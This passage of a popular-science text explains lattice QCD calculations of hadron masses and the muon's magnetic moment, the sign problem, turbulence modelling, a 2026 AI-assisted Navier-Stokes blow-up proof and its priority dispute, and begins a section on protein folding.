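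A particle's mass comes from how quickly a signal fades. The computer places three quarks with the properties of a proton at one time on the grid and calculates the correlation $C(t)$ with the same combination $t$ steps later. After the first few steps, $C(t)$ falls as $e^{-aMt}$, where $a$ is the grid spacing and $M$ the mass (in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant drop out), so

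$$aM=\log\frac{C(t)}{C(t+1)}$$

At a spacing of 0.085 femtometres (fm, $10^{-15}$ metres), a proton's signal falls by about a third per step.

Physicists must correct this mass in three ways before comparing it with the real one. First, they repeat the calculation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero, since the error shrinks as a known power of $a$. Halving the spacing in the same volume multiplies the number of points by 16. Second, they correct for the finite width $L$ of the box, which causes an error that falls roughly as $e^{-M_\pi L}$, where $M_\pi$ is the mass of the pion, the lightest hadron. Dürr and colleagues recommend $M_\pi L$ of at least 4, which for a real pion means a box almost 6 fm wide. Third, because light quarks take more computing, many calculations have used quarks that are too heavy and extrapolated down to the real masses.

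### The masses of hadrons

Dürr and colleagues were the first to control all of these errors together for the light hadrons. They used three spacings, from 0.125 down to 0.065 fm, boxes up to about 4 fm wide, and pions as light as 190 MeV (the real one is about 135). QCD has three adjustable inputs at this level of detail: the coupling, the mass of the strange quark, and a shared mass for the up and down quarks. They fixed these with the measured masses of three particles, the pion, the kaon and the Ξ. The masses of nine other hadrons then followed with nothing left to adjust. Six of them are given here, with the statistical and systematic errors combined:

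| Particle | Calculated mass (MeV) | Measured mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 775 ± 32 | 775 |
| Proton and neutron (average) | 936 ± 33 | 939 |
| Λ | 1114 ± 16 | 1116 |
| Δ | 1248 ± 115 | 1232 |
| Σ* | 1427 ± 58 | 1385 |
| Ω | 1676 ± 25 | 1672 |

A 3.5 per cent margin of error for the proton's mass is large for particle physics, and the 9 per cent margin for the Δ is wide enough that a considerable mistake could go unnoticed. But the calculation also shows that about 95 per cent of a proton's mass comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons confined inside it, and only a small part from the mass of the quarks themselves.

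Physicists have also worked backwards from measured particle masses to find the quark masses, which standard experiments can't measure because quarks never appear alone. In *Lattice QCD at the physical point*, Fodor and colleagues (2010) determined the light quark masses to better than 2 per cent, using simulated pions with masses down to and below the real value. CERN Courier reports that a more recent lattice calculation used only low-energy inputs to find the strong coupling to within 0.5 per cent, compared with about 0.8 per cent for the world average. Physicists can use that value to predict collider results without having fitted it to collider data.

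The difference between the neutron's mass and the proton's is a much finer test. The neutron is heavier by 1.29 MeV, only 0.14 per cent. If the difference were less than about a third of this, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons. Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues (2014), in *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference*, had to give the up and down quarks different masses and add electromagnetism to the simulation. The electric force has a long range, so the error from the box's finite size fell only as a power of its width instead of exponentially. The effect was also so small that statistical noise could hide it, so they ran many of the simulations with electromagnetism at more than ten times its real strength and interpolated back to the real value.

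A lattice calculation found that the neutron is 1.51 ± 0.28 MeV heavier than the proton. The down quark's greater mass contributes 2.52 MeV to the difference, and electromagnetism reduces it by 1.00 MeV. The result is five standard deviations from zero, so it explains why the neutron is heavier, though it is far less precise than the measured value. *The neutron-proton mass difference* (Romiti, 2022) used another lattice method and obtained a compatible but less precise value of 1.73 ± 0.69 MeV.

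### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon is a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Dirac's equation gives the strength of this magnet, the g-factor, as exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1 per cent. Physicists quote half the excess over 2, written $a_\mu$. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a mismatch between the calculated and measured values could reveal them.

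At Fermilab in Illinois, experimenters sent muons around a magnetic ring with a radius of 7.1 metres and measured how fast their magnetic axes turned relative to their direction of travel. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, reported the final result, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group that agrees on a reference prediction, published its latest one in the same year. In units of $10^{-11}$, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, give these values:

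| Contribution to $a_\mu$ | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong force: vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Strong force: light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total prediction | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured (world average) | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The strong force supplies 0.006 per cent of the total and nearly all of the uncertainty. Most of the strong-force contribution comes from vacuum polarization, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks. Until recently physicists inferred the main part of the vacuum polarization contribution from experiments. They measured how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons at each energy, then used a known integral to convert the rates into a contribution to $a_\mu$. *A new evaluation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation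 contributions* (Davier, Hoecker and colleagues, 2019) put that main part at 6,940 ± 40 in the same units. The resulting prediction was 3.3 standard deviations from the measured value, which encouraged hopes of finding new particles.

On a lattice, the same quantity is

$$a_\mu^{\text{LO-HVP}}=\alpha^2\int_0^\infty K(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

where $\alpha\approx1/137$ is the strength of electromagnetism, $C(t)$ is the correlation between quark currents a time $t$ apart, and $K(t)$ is a known weighting function. In 2020 the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration calculated it with an error below 1 per cent. According to *Theoretical summary of Moriond 2022* (2022), the result was about 140 units, or 2 per cent, above the estimates from collider data. That was enough to bring the prediction close to the measured value, but it left two theoretical estimates in conflict.

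The Theory Initiative has since switched to the lattice. Its lattice average for the main part is 7,132 ± 61, and the total prediction now differs from experiment by 38 ± 63, so the discrepancy has disappeared. Aliberti and colleagues gave no collider-based estimate because a newer measurement with the CMD-3 detector in Novosibirsk disagreed too strongly with earlier ones to form a meaningful average, and they found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the data. An expert panel had questioned the CMD-3 team about every part of the analysis and found no mistake. The switch moved the prediction by more than the uncertainty stated in 2020, which covered only the problems known at the time.

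Support for the lattice value comes mainly from independent calculations. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, note that groups from Mainz and the RBC/UKQCD collaboration have confirmed it, though with larger errors. The BMW team also blinded its latest analysis by first multiplying the data by unknown random numbers, which it removed only when the analysis was final.

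The latest calculation, *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), gives 7,151 ± 34, which puts the prediction for $a_\mu$ only half a standard deviation from the measurement. It uses collider data for the part of the integral beyond 2.8 fm, so it isn't a pure first-principles calculation. This part is less than 5 per cent of the total, but it is the hardest to simulate because of statistical noise and the size of the box. The collider experiments agree with each other at these low energies. *Utility of a hybrid approach to the hadronic vacuum polarisation contribution* (Davies, Kronfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested the hybrid method by changing the distance beyond which collider data are used, which should not affect the total, and got a result consistent with BMW's.

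Nobody has explained the conflict with the older collider data. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller, related contribution and found that it differs by 4.6 standard deviations from the collider estimate that excludes CMD-3. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes the conflict as the puzzle that has replaced the original one.

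### Dense matter and the sign problem

Monte Carlo sampling needs weights that can serve as probabilities. In the calculations above, they can. But in dense matter, such as the inside of a neutron star, quarks greatly outnumber antiquarks, and the determinant generally becomes a complex number. Physicists can sample with the size of the weight instead and put its phase $s$ into the average:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\langle O\,s\rangle}{\langle s\rangle}$$

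Both averages on the right are sums of terms that nearly cancel, and $\langle s\rangle$ shrinks exponentially as the volume grows. If it is 0.1 in one box, it is about 0.01 in a box twice as large and $10^{-6}$ in one six times as large. Since the noise in an average of $n$ samples falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, distinguishing $10^{-6}$ from zero takes more than $10^{12}$ samples. Physicists call this the sign problem, and it prevents them from using the standard method to calculate the properties of cold, dense nuclear matter, even though they do not doubt the equation.

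Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese showed in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* (2005) that a general solution to the sign problem almost certainly doesn't exist. They started with a spin glass, a grid of tiny magnets in which randomly chosen pairs of neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way, and the other pairs when they point in opposite ways. Finding the grid's lowest energy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They rewrote the spin glass as a quantum system in which the random couplings appear as negative weights. Without the negative signs, the system would be an ordinary magnet, which is easy to sample. A method that removed the sign problem from every system in polynomial time would therefore also solve the spin glass, and every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

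The theorem does not show whether dense QCD is one of the hard cases. The spin glass is hard because its couplings are random, whereas QCD has the same coupling everywhere. Some systems also have a symmetry that can be used to remove the sign problem. *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010) gives the Hubbard model with one electron per site as an example. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) points out that no known criterion identifies an NP-hard case in advance. A special method for dense QCD remains possible, but after decades of work physicists don't have one that reaches the densities inside a neutron star.

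### Critical slowing down

Each new configuration is a modified version of the last, so successive samples are not independent. Dürr and colleagues found that the correlation lasted less than about ten rounds of updating for simple quantities, and they kept every tenth configuration. The correlation lasts longer on finer grids, which physicists call critical slowing down. It lasts longest for the topological charge, a whole number that counts twists in the gluon field. To change this number, the simulation must pass through configurations that become extremely unlikely as the grid spacing $a$ shrinks. Stefan Schaefer, Rainer Sommer and Francesco Virotta found in 2010 that the number of rounds needed grew roughly as $a^{-5}$. Halving the spacing would then require 32 times as many rounds, each on 16 times as many points.

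A better algorithm can sometimes remove the delay. When Borsanyi and colleagues added electromagnetism, the photon field at first took several thousand rounds to produce an independent sample. They greatly reduced the delay by splitting the field into waves of different lengths and updating the long waves in larger steps. The same method does not work for gluons in any simple way, because gluon waves of different lengths interact strongly.

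Since 2019, researchers have tried to use machine learning to avoid the chain of small changes. Michael Albergo, Gurtej Kanwar and Phiala Shanahan proposed training a neural network to turn random numbers directly into configurations. A correction step accepts or rejects each one, so an imperfect network slows the sampling but does not bias the answer. Large grids are difficult because small errors in each region multiply, and with a network of fixed quality the fraction of accepted configurations falls exponentially with the volume. Ryan Abbott and colleagues demonstrated the method for QCD with quarks in 2022 on a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 points. The finest grid in BMW's muon calculation has 128 × 128 × 128 × 192, or about 400 million points. None of the hadron mass or muon results described here used a learned sampler.

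### Better algorithms and faster machines

Lattice physicists usually credit their progress to both ideas and computers. Fodor and colleagues, for example, cite "several decades of theoretical, algorithmic and hardware development" without saying how much each contributed. The years from 2001 to 2006 allow a rough comparison. In 2001 Akira Ukawa estimated that 100 independent configurations in a box 3 fm wide, with a spacing of 0.1 fm and light quarks of 20 MeV, would take about 5 teraflop-years of computing. One teraflop-year is a year's work for a machine that does a trillion operations per second. In 2006 Luigi Del Debbio, Leonardo Giusti, Martin Lüscher and colleagues estimated that the same task would take about 0.05 teraflop-years, a hundredth as much, mainly because they had found a better way to handle the quark determinant. Over the same five years, the speed of the world's fastest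 supercomputer rose from about 7 to 280 teraflops, a factor of 40.

The comparison isn't exact, since Ukawa was extrapolating from simulations with heavier quarks. His estimate rose with the inverse cube of the quark mass, and the later one only with the inverse, so the improvement at the real masses of the up and down quarks would be larger by another factor of about 30.

The improvement in BMW's muon calculations is harder to attribute to separate causes. Stokes and colleagues report that the error fell by a factor of 3.4 between 2017 and 2020 and by a further factor of 1.6 by 2024. If statistical noise had been the only error, this reduction would have taken about 30 times as many samples. But the largest error in 2017 came from the limited size of the 6 fm box, and more samples at that size would not have reduced it. To correct for it, the team ran separate simulations in an 11 fm box,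 which took a lot of computing. They also used new noise-reduction methods, switched to a different particle mass to set the scale, and included small effects that they had previously only estimated. For the 2024 result, they added a finer grid and split the integral into time ranges so that they could treat each source of error where it was largest.

Most of the latest calculation ran on supercomputers at the Jülich research centre, according to its press release *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026). They included JUPITER, the first in Europe to reach a billion billion operations per second. Fifty years of better ideas have made lattice simulations far more efficient, but nobody has found a way to calculate the proton's mass from QCD to this accuracy without running one.

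## Turbulent flow

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of smoke above a fire or of water in a fast-flowing pipe. Its governing equation dates from the first half of the nineteenth century and contains no quantum mechanics. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes worked it out by applying Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid. For a fluid of constant density, such as water or slow-moving air, the Navier-Stokes equations are

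$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t}+(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}=-\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{f},\qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density, $\nu$ the viscosity, which measures internal friction, and $\mathbf{f}$ any outside force per unit mass, such as gravity or the push of a paddle. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid as it moves. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so that as much flows into any small region as flows out. The difficult term, $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}$, multiplies the velocity by its own gradient and arises because a fluid carries its own motion along.

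In a flow with typical speed $U$ and size $L$, this term is about $U^2/L$ and the friction term is about $\nu U/L^2$. Their ratio is the Reynolds number:

$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{UL}{\nu}$$

Osborne Reynolds studied the transition to turbulence in 1883 by releasing dye into water flowing through glass pipes. At low Reynolds numbers, the dye stayed in a straight thread. Above about 2,000, it usually broke up into eddies, though he could delay this to more than 10,000 by keeping the water very still beforehand. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 10 cm wide has a Reynolds number of 100,000. For a wing 2.5 metres from front to back, moving through air at 60 metres per second, the number is ten million.

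### The cost of simulating every eddy

Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and these into smaller ones still, until viscosity turns their motion into heat. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov estimated in 1941 how small the smallest eddies are. An eddy of size $L$ and speed $U$ has an energy of about $U^2$ per unit mass and loses it in about the time $L/U$ that it takes to turn over. Energy therefore passes to smaller eddies at a rate $\varepsilon\approx U^3/L$. Kolmogorov assumed that the smallest size, $\eta$, depends only on this rate and on the viscosity. Only one combination of the two has the units of length:

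$$\eta=\left(\frac{\nu^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{L}{\eta}\approx\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$$

A direct simulation, which follows every eddy, needs about $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$ grid points in each of three directions, or $\mathrm{Re}^{9/4}$ in all. The time step can't be much longer than the time the fluid takes to cross one grid cell, so following the flow for one turnover of the largest eddies takes about $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$ steps. The total work therefore grows as $\mathrm{Re}^3$.

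| Flow | Re | Grid points | Time steps | Updates of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in a 10 cm pipe at 1 m/s | $10^5$ | $1.8\times10^{11}$ | 5,600 | $10^{15}$ |
| Air over a 2.5 m wing at 60 m/s | $10^7$ | $5.6\times10^{15}$ | 180,000 | $10^{21}$ |
| Water along a 300 m ship at 10 m/s | $3\times10^9$ | $2\times10^{21}$ | 13 million | $3\times10^{28}$ |

The largest published simulation of this kind, by P. K. Yeung and colleagues, ran on the Frontier supercomputer with 32,768 points on each side of a cube, or 35 trillion in total. Simulating the wing would take about 160 times as many points and 870 times as much computation. Just storing three single-precision velocity components at each point would require 67 petabytes, roughly seven times Frontier's memory.

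These are rough estimates, since the derivation ignores constant factors. They are also optimistic for a wing, because Yeung's cube has no walls and the eddies next to a solid surface are especially small. Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin estimated in 2012 that for flow along a wall the number of points grows as about $\mathrm{Re}^{2.64}$ instead of $\mathrm{Re}^{2.25}$.

This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in quantum chemistry. Doubling the speed of the flow multiplies the work by only 8. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would make up a factor of 870 in about 20 years. At that rate, simulating the ship would have to wait nearly 50 years longer than simulating the wing.

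### Averaging and the closure problem

Engineers rarely need to know where each eddy is. The average lift and drag on a wing are usually enough, so one approach is to average the equations and solve for the averages directly. Reynolds tried this in 1895 by splitting the velocity into its average and a fluctuation, $u_i=\bar u_i+u_i'$, where $i$ stands for one of the three directions.

The trouble comes from the term that multiplies the velocity by itself, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. Suppose the wind blows at 1 metre per second half the time and at 3 the other half. Its average speed is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of the squared speed is 5. The averaged equation therefore contains an extra term (with a sum over the three values of $j$, and no outside force):

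$$\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial t}+\bar u_j\,\partial_j\bar u_i=-\frac{1}{\rho}\,\partial_i\bar p+\nu\nabla^2\bar u_i-\partial_j\,\overline{u_i'u_j'}$$

The quantity $\overline{u_i'u_j'}$, called the Reynolds stress, is the momentum that eddies carry across the average flow. It has six unknown components at every point. An equation for them can be derived from the Navier-Stokes equations, but it contains averages of products of three fluctuations. The equation for those averages contains products of four, and so on without end. At every stage there are more unknowns than equations. This is called the closure problem, and a faster computer does not help with it.

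The usual remedy is to guess a formula for the missing term. Joseph Boussinesq suggested in 1877 that eddies mix momentum much as extra viscosity would. In the widely used k-epsilon model, this extra viscosity is

$$\nu_t=C_\mu\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $k$ is the energy of the fluctuations per unit mass. The model has two more equations, for $k$ and $\varepsilon$, and five constants in total. Brian Launder and Brian Spalding published the standard values in 1974: 0.09, 1.44, 1.92, 1.0 and 1.3. The first, $C_\mu$, reflects measurements near walls, where the stress is about 0.3 times $k$ (the square of 0.3 is 0.09).

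The third constant, 1.92, controls how fast turbulence dies away after air passes through a wire grid. In the model, $k$ falls with time as $t^{-n}$, where $n=1/(1.92-1)\approx1.09$. Experiments tend to give an $n$ of about 1.3. Setting the constant to 1.77 would fit them better, but each constant is a compromise because the full set has to work for many flows. The model still fails for some of them. It predicts about the right spreading rate for a jet from a long slot, but a rate too high by a quarter or more for a jet from a round hole.

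Large-eddy simulation needs less guesswork. The computer follows the eddies that are bigger than the grid spacing $\Delta$ and uses a formula only for the effect of smaller ones. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed the best-known formula in 1963:

$$\nu_t=(C_s\Delta)^2\,|S|$$

Here $|S|$ is the local rate at which the flow shears. Douglas Lilly used a measured constant from Kolmogorov's theory to calculate that $C_s$ should be about 0.17. But for flow between two walls, engineers had to lower it to about 0.1, which reduces the added viscosity to about a third. In 1991 Massimo Germano and colleagues found a way to estimate the coefficient during the simulation by comparing eddies of two sizes. This removes a fitted number but keeps the assumption that small eddies act like viscosity. By the standard used for the lattice calculations, only direct simulation is a first-principles method.

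### Lost eddies and lasting statistics

Even a perfect simulation would not predict individual eddies for long, because turbulence is chaotic. For the number-doubling rule in the first section, each extra decimal place in the starting value extends the forecast by three or four steps. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that turbulence is less generous than this. On Kolmogorov's scaling, an eddy of size $\ell$ turns over in a time proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$, and an error in eddies of one size spoils those twice as large after about one turnover. If observers halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure, they gain one more turnover, but it lasts only 0.63 times as long as the one before. However fine the measurements, all these gains add up to

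$$1+0.63+0.63^2+\dots\approx2.7$$

turnovers of the largest eddies. Lorenz put the limit for weather at roughly two weeks. His argument is a scaling estimate and not a proof, and it stops applying below $\eta$, where viscosity smooths the flow. But in the atmosphere $\eta$ is about a millimetre, and nobody is going to measure the wind at every millimetre.

The averages are much steadier. In a long, smooth pipe, the pressure lost to friction is proportional to a factor $f$ that depends only on the Reynolds number. For smooth, non-turbulent flow, the Navier-Stokes equations have an exact solution, and it gives $f=64/\mathrm{Re}$. For turbulent flow engineers use a formula from Ludwig Prandtl, with constants adjusted to measurements that Johann Nikuradse made in the early 1930s:

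$$\frac{1}{\sqrt f}=2.0\,\log_{10}\!\left(\mathrm{Re}\sqrt f\right)-0.8$$

In the 10 cm water pipe, the friction factor $f$ is 0.018, which is 28 times the value without turbulence. The pump must supply about 9 kilopascals of pressure for every 100 metres of pipe. This calculation doesn't require knowledge of individual eddies, and its result doesn't become less accurate over time.

Kolmogorov derived one effective law of turbulence with no fitted constant at all. Take two points a distance $r$ apart, and let $\delta u$ be the difference between their velocities along the line that joins them. If $r$ is much larger than $\eta$ and much smaller than the largest eddies, then on average

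$$\langle(\delta u)^3\rangle=-\frac45\,\varepsilon r$$

To derive Kolmogorov's four-fifths law, one multiplies the equation for the velocity at each of two points by the velocity at the other and averages the result. This relates averages of products of two velocities to averages of products of three, which is normally where the closure problem begins. Kolmogorov assumed that the statistics are the same at every place and in every direction. The pressure then drops out, and viscosity matters only at distances smaller than those the law covers. At a given distance, the average cube of the velocity difference therefore depends only on $\varepsilon$, the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. The average is negative because energy passes in that direction. The derivation also assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays above zero as the viscosity becomes very small. Experiments support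 this, but nobody has proved it from the equations.

His more famous result concerns how energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let $\kappa$ be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and $E(\kappa)$ the energy per unit of wavenumber. If $E$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, the units allow only one formula:

$$E(\kappa)=C\,\varepsilon^{2/3}\kappa^{-5/3}$$

The argument doesn't use the Navier-Stokes equations, and the constant $C$, about 1.5, has to come from experiments. Its prediction still agrees well with measurements. In 1962 Harold Grant, Robert Stewart and Alex Moilliet published measurements from a tidal channel off Vancouver Island, where the flow had a Reynolds number of about $3\times10^8$, and the spectrum followed the −5/3 power over a wide range of eddy sizes.

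The same reasoning predicts that the average of $(\delta u)^p$ grows as $r^{p/3}$ for any power $p$. For $p=3$ this agrees with the derived law. For higher powers it fails because violent motion is concentrated in a small part of the fluid, which physicists call intermittency. For the sixth power, measurements give an exponent of about 1.78 instead of 2. At a thousandth of the size of the largest eddies, this makes the average nearly five times what the simple scaling predicts. Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Lévêque proposed a formula in 1994 that fits the measured exponents well, but it rests on assumptions about the most violent structures in the flow, and nobody has derived the exponents from the governing equation.

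### Why engineers still use wind tunnels

If lengths are measured in units of $L$ and speeds in units of $U$, the Reynolds number is the only parameter left in the equations, apart from any outside force. Two flows around objects of the same shape and with the same Reynolds number are therefore the same flow at different scales. This lets an engineer measure the forces on a small model and convert them to those on a full-sized wing without solving the equations.

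Matching the Reynolds number can be difficult. A one-tenth scale model of the wing in the example would need air at 600 metres per second, faster than sound, where air no longer behaves as an incompressible fluid. The European Transonic Windtunnel in Cologne avoids the need for such speeds by using pressurised nitrogen at temperatures down to about −160 °C, which has a much lower $\nu$ than ordinary air.

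Averaged models work well for an aircraft in steady cruise, where the air follows the surface of the wing. They are less reliable when the flow separates from the surface, as it does near a stall. In a 2014 study for NASA, Jeffrey Slotnick and colleagues identified this as a severe limit on the use of simulation in aircraft design. Simulation has nevertheless replaced much physical testing. According to the Boeing engineer Doug Ball, the company tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 and only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later. Engineers use the remaining tests partly to check the closure models in conditions where their constants may not hold.

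### The blow-up proof of 2026

Mathematicians have long asked a more basic question about the equations, whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. If it doesn't, its speed becomes infinite within a finite time, which is called a blow-up or singularity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but could not show that they remain smooth. Conservation of energy alone does not rule out a blow-up in three dimensions. A swirl half as wide and twice as fast needs only half the energy, because it has four times the energy per unit of volume but an eighth of the volume. A flow could therefore, in principle, keep concentrating into smaller and faster swirls.

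In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the official statement by Charles Fefferman of Princeton allows four ways to win the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever. The other two, C and D, require an example of a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

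On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had proved C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful attempt used about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and exchange messages. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

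Any smooth velocity field solves the forced equation for some force, since one can put the velocity into the equation and call whatever is left over $\mathbf{f}$. The hard part is to keep the leftover smooth at the very moment when the velocity becomes infinite. OpenAI's solution starts with fluid at rest and develops into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote part of the proof in a more readable form. If the blow-up happens at time 1 and $\lambda=\sqrt{1-t}$, the width of the core shrinks as $\lambda$, its length as $\lambda^{1-\delta}$, and its speed grows as $\lambda^{-1-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a positive number below 1/200. The energy in the core is its volume times the square of the speed:

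$$\lambda^2\cdot\lambda^{1-\delta}\cdot\lambda^{-2-2\delta}=\lambda^{1-3\delta}$$

This goes to zero, so an infinite speed at the end requires no infinite energy.

Substituting this flow into the equation leaves a large remainder. Its main part is the derivative of a stress, the same form as the unknown term in the averaged equations. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), shows how to cancel that part by adding rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. The remainder after this cancellation fades faster than any power of $\lambda$ near the singularity, so it is smooth enough to serve as the external force.

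Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years developing ways to produce a blow-up with a force, mostly for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They built a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, each finer than the last. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so that each new layer takes over the motion at the right moment before the blow-up. By 2023 the pair had a blow-up for Euler, but the forces from the separate layers added up to a force that was not smooth. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes this combined force as having, in effect, a well-behaved first derivative but no guaranteed second derivative.

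Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, pursued this approach with the help of several AI models. They obtained a smooth force for the Euler equations in August and released the result, with a Lean proof, just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao called it "a remarkable achievement". Quanta Magazine reported that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story.

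Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that Buckmaster publicly alleged that OpenAI had concentrated on the forced version only after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. He also asked whether its model had learned from the drafts they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but said he did not know. OpenAI confirmed that a rumour had prompted its effort on 1 September. It said that it had given all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, that neither its staff nor the agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It recognized their priority on forced Euler. OpenAI initially said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Hindustan Times reported that the company later said an internal investigation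 had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

Mathematicians have mostly treated the theorem itself as correct. Lei and Ren call it "a major advance", and others have already built on it. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) brings a given flow to rest in one spot and then places a tiny copy of OpenAI's solution there. For a fluid that starts at rest, this shows that any smooth force has forces that cause blow-up arbitrarily close to it, if closeness is measured in a way that gives little weight to fine detail.

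There are two main reservations. First, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean version does not correspond to the argument in ordinary language, so checking one gives no assurance about the other. If Hansen is right, people still need to check the written argument, but this would not make the theorem false, because Lean checks the formal proof independently. The second reservation is that the force is a loophole. Scientific American pointed out that most experts leave it out when they state the problem because they assume it makes no difference.

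On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper, along with a Lean formalization, that claims to prove that solutions of the unforced Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as a familiar one: find an approximate solution by computer that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. He considers the general idea clear but says that a proper written proof needs more work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result.

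The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a proof to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money. In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, was still undecided about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

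The proof does not change what anyone can predict about a real flow. It concerns a motion that the agents designed, with a force specified at every point and moment, and does not address the drag on a wing. The equations also stop describing a real fluid well before the singularity. Water becomes noticeably compressible as its speed approaches that of sound, about 1,500 metres per second, and at small enough sizes it consists of separate molecules. By the scaling above, the vortex's core would have to shrink by a factor of more than $10^{60}$ for its length-to-width ratio to double. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassured readers that the result does not affect weather forecasting or aircraft design.

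A proof that a smooth solution exists for every wing at every speed would have been no more useful to an engineer than a disproof. Computing the solution at a Reynolds number of ten million would still have taken about $10^{21}$ updates.

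## Protein folding

Simulating a folding protein, like simulating a turbulent flow, takes an enormous number of small steps. But since 2020 biologists have often been able to get the protein's final shape, the result they want most, without a simulation.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, drawn from 20 kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. In water, most chains fold into a compact shape within microseconds to minutes, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell.

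Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its shape. He worked with ribonuclease A, an enzyme of 124 residues with four sulphur bridges within its chain. When he added urea and a chemical that breaks the bridges, the enzyme unfolded and stopped working. When he removed both chemicals, almost all of the enzyme regained the right bridges and worked again, even though the eight residues that form them can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. When he let the bridges form while urea kept the chain loose, he recovered only about 1 per cent of the activity, roughly what random pairing would give.

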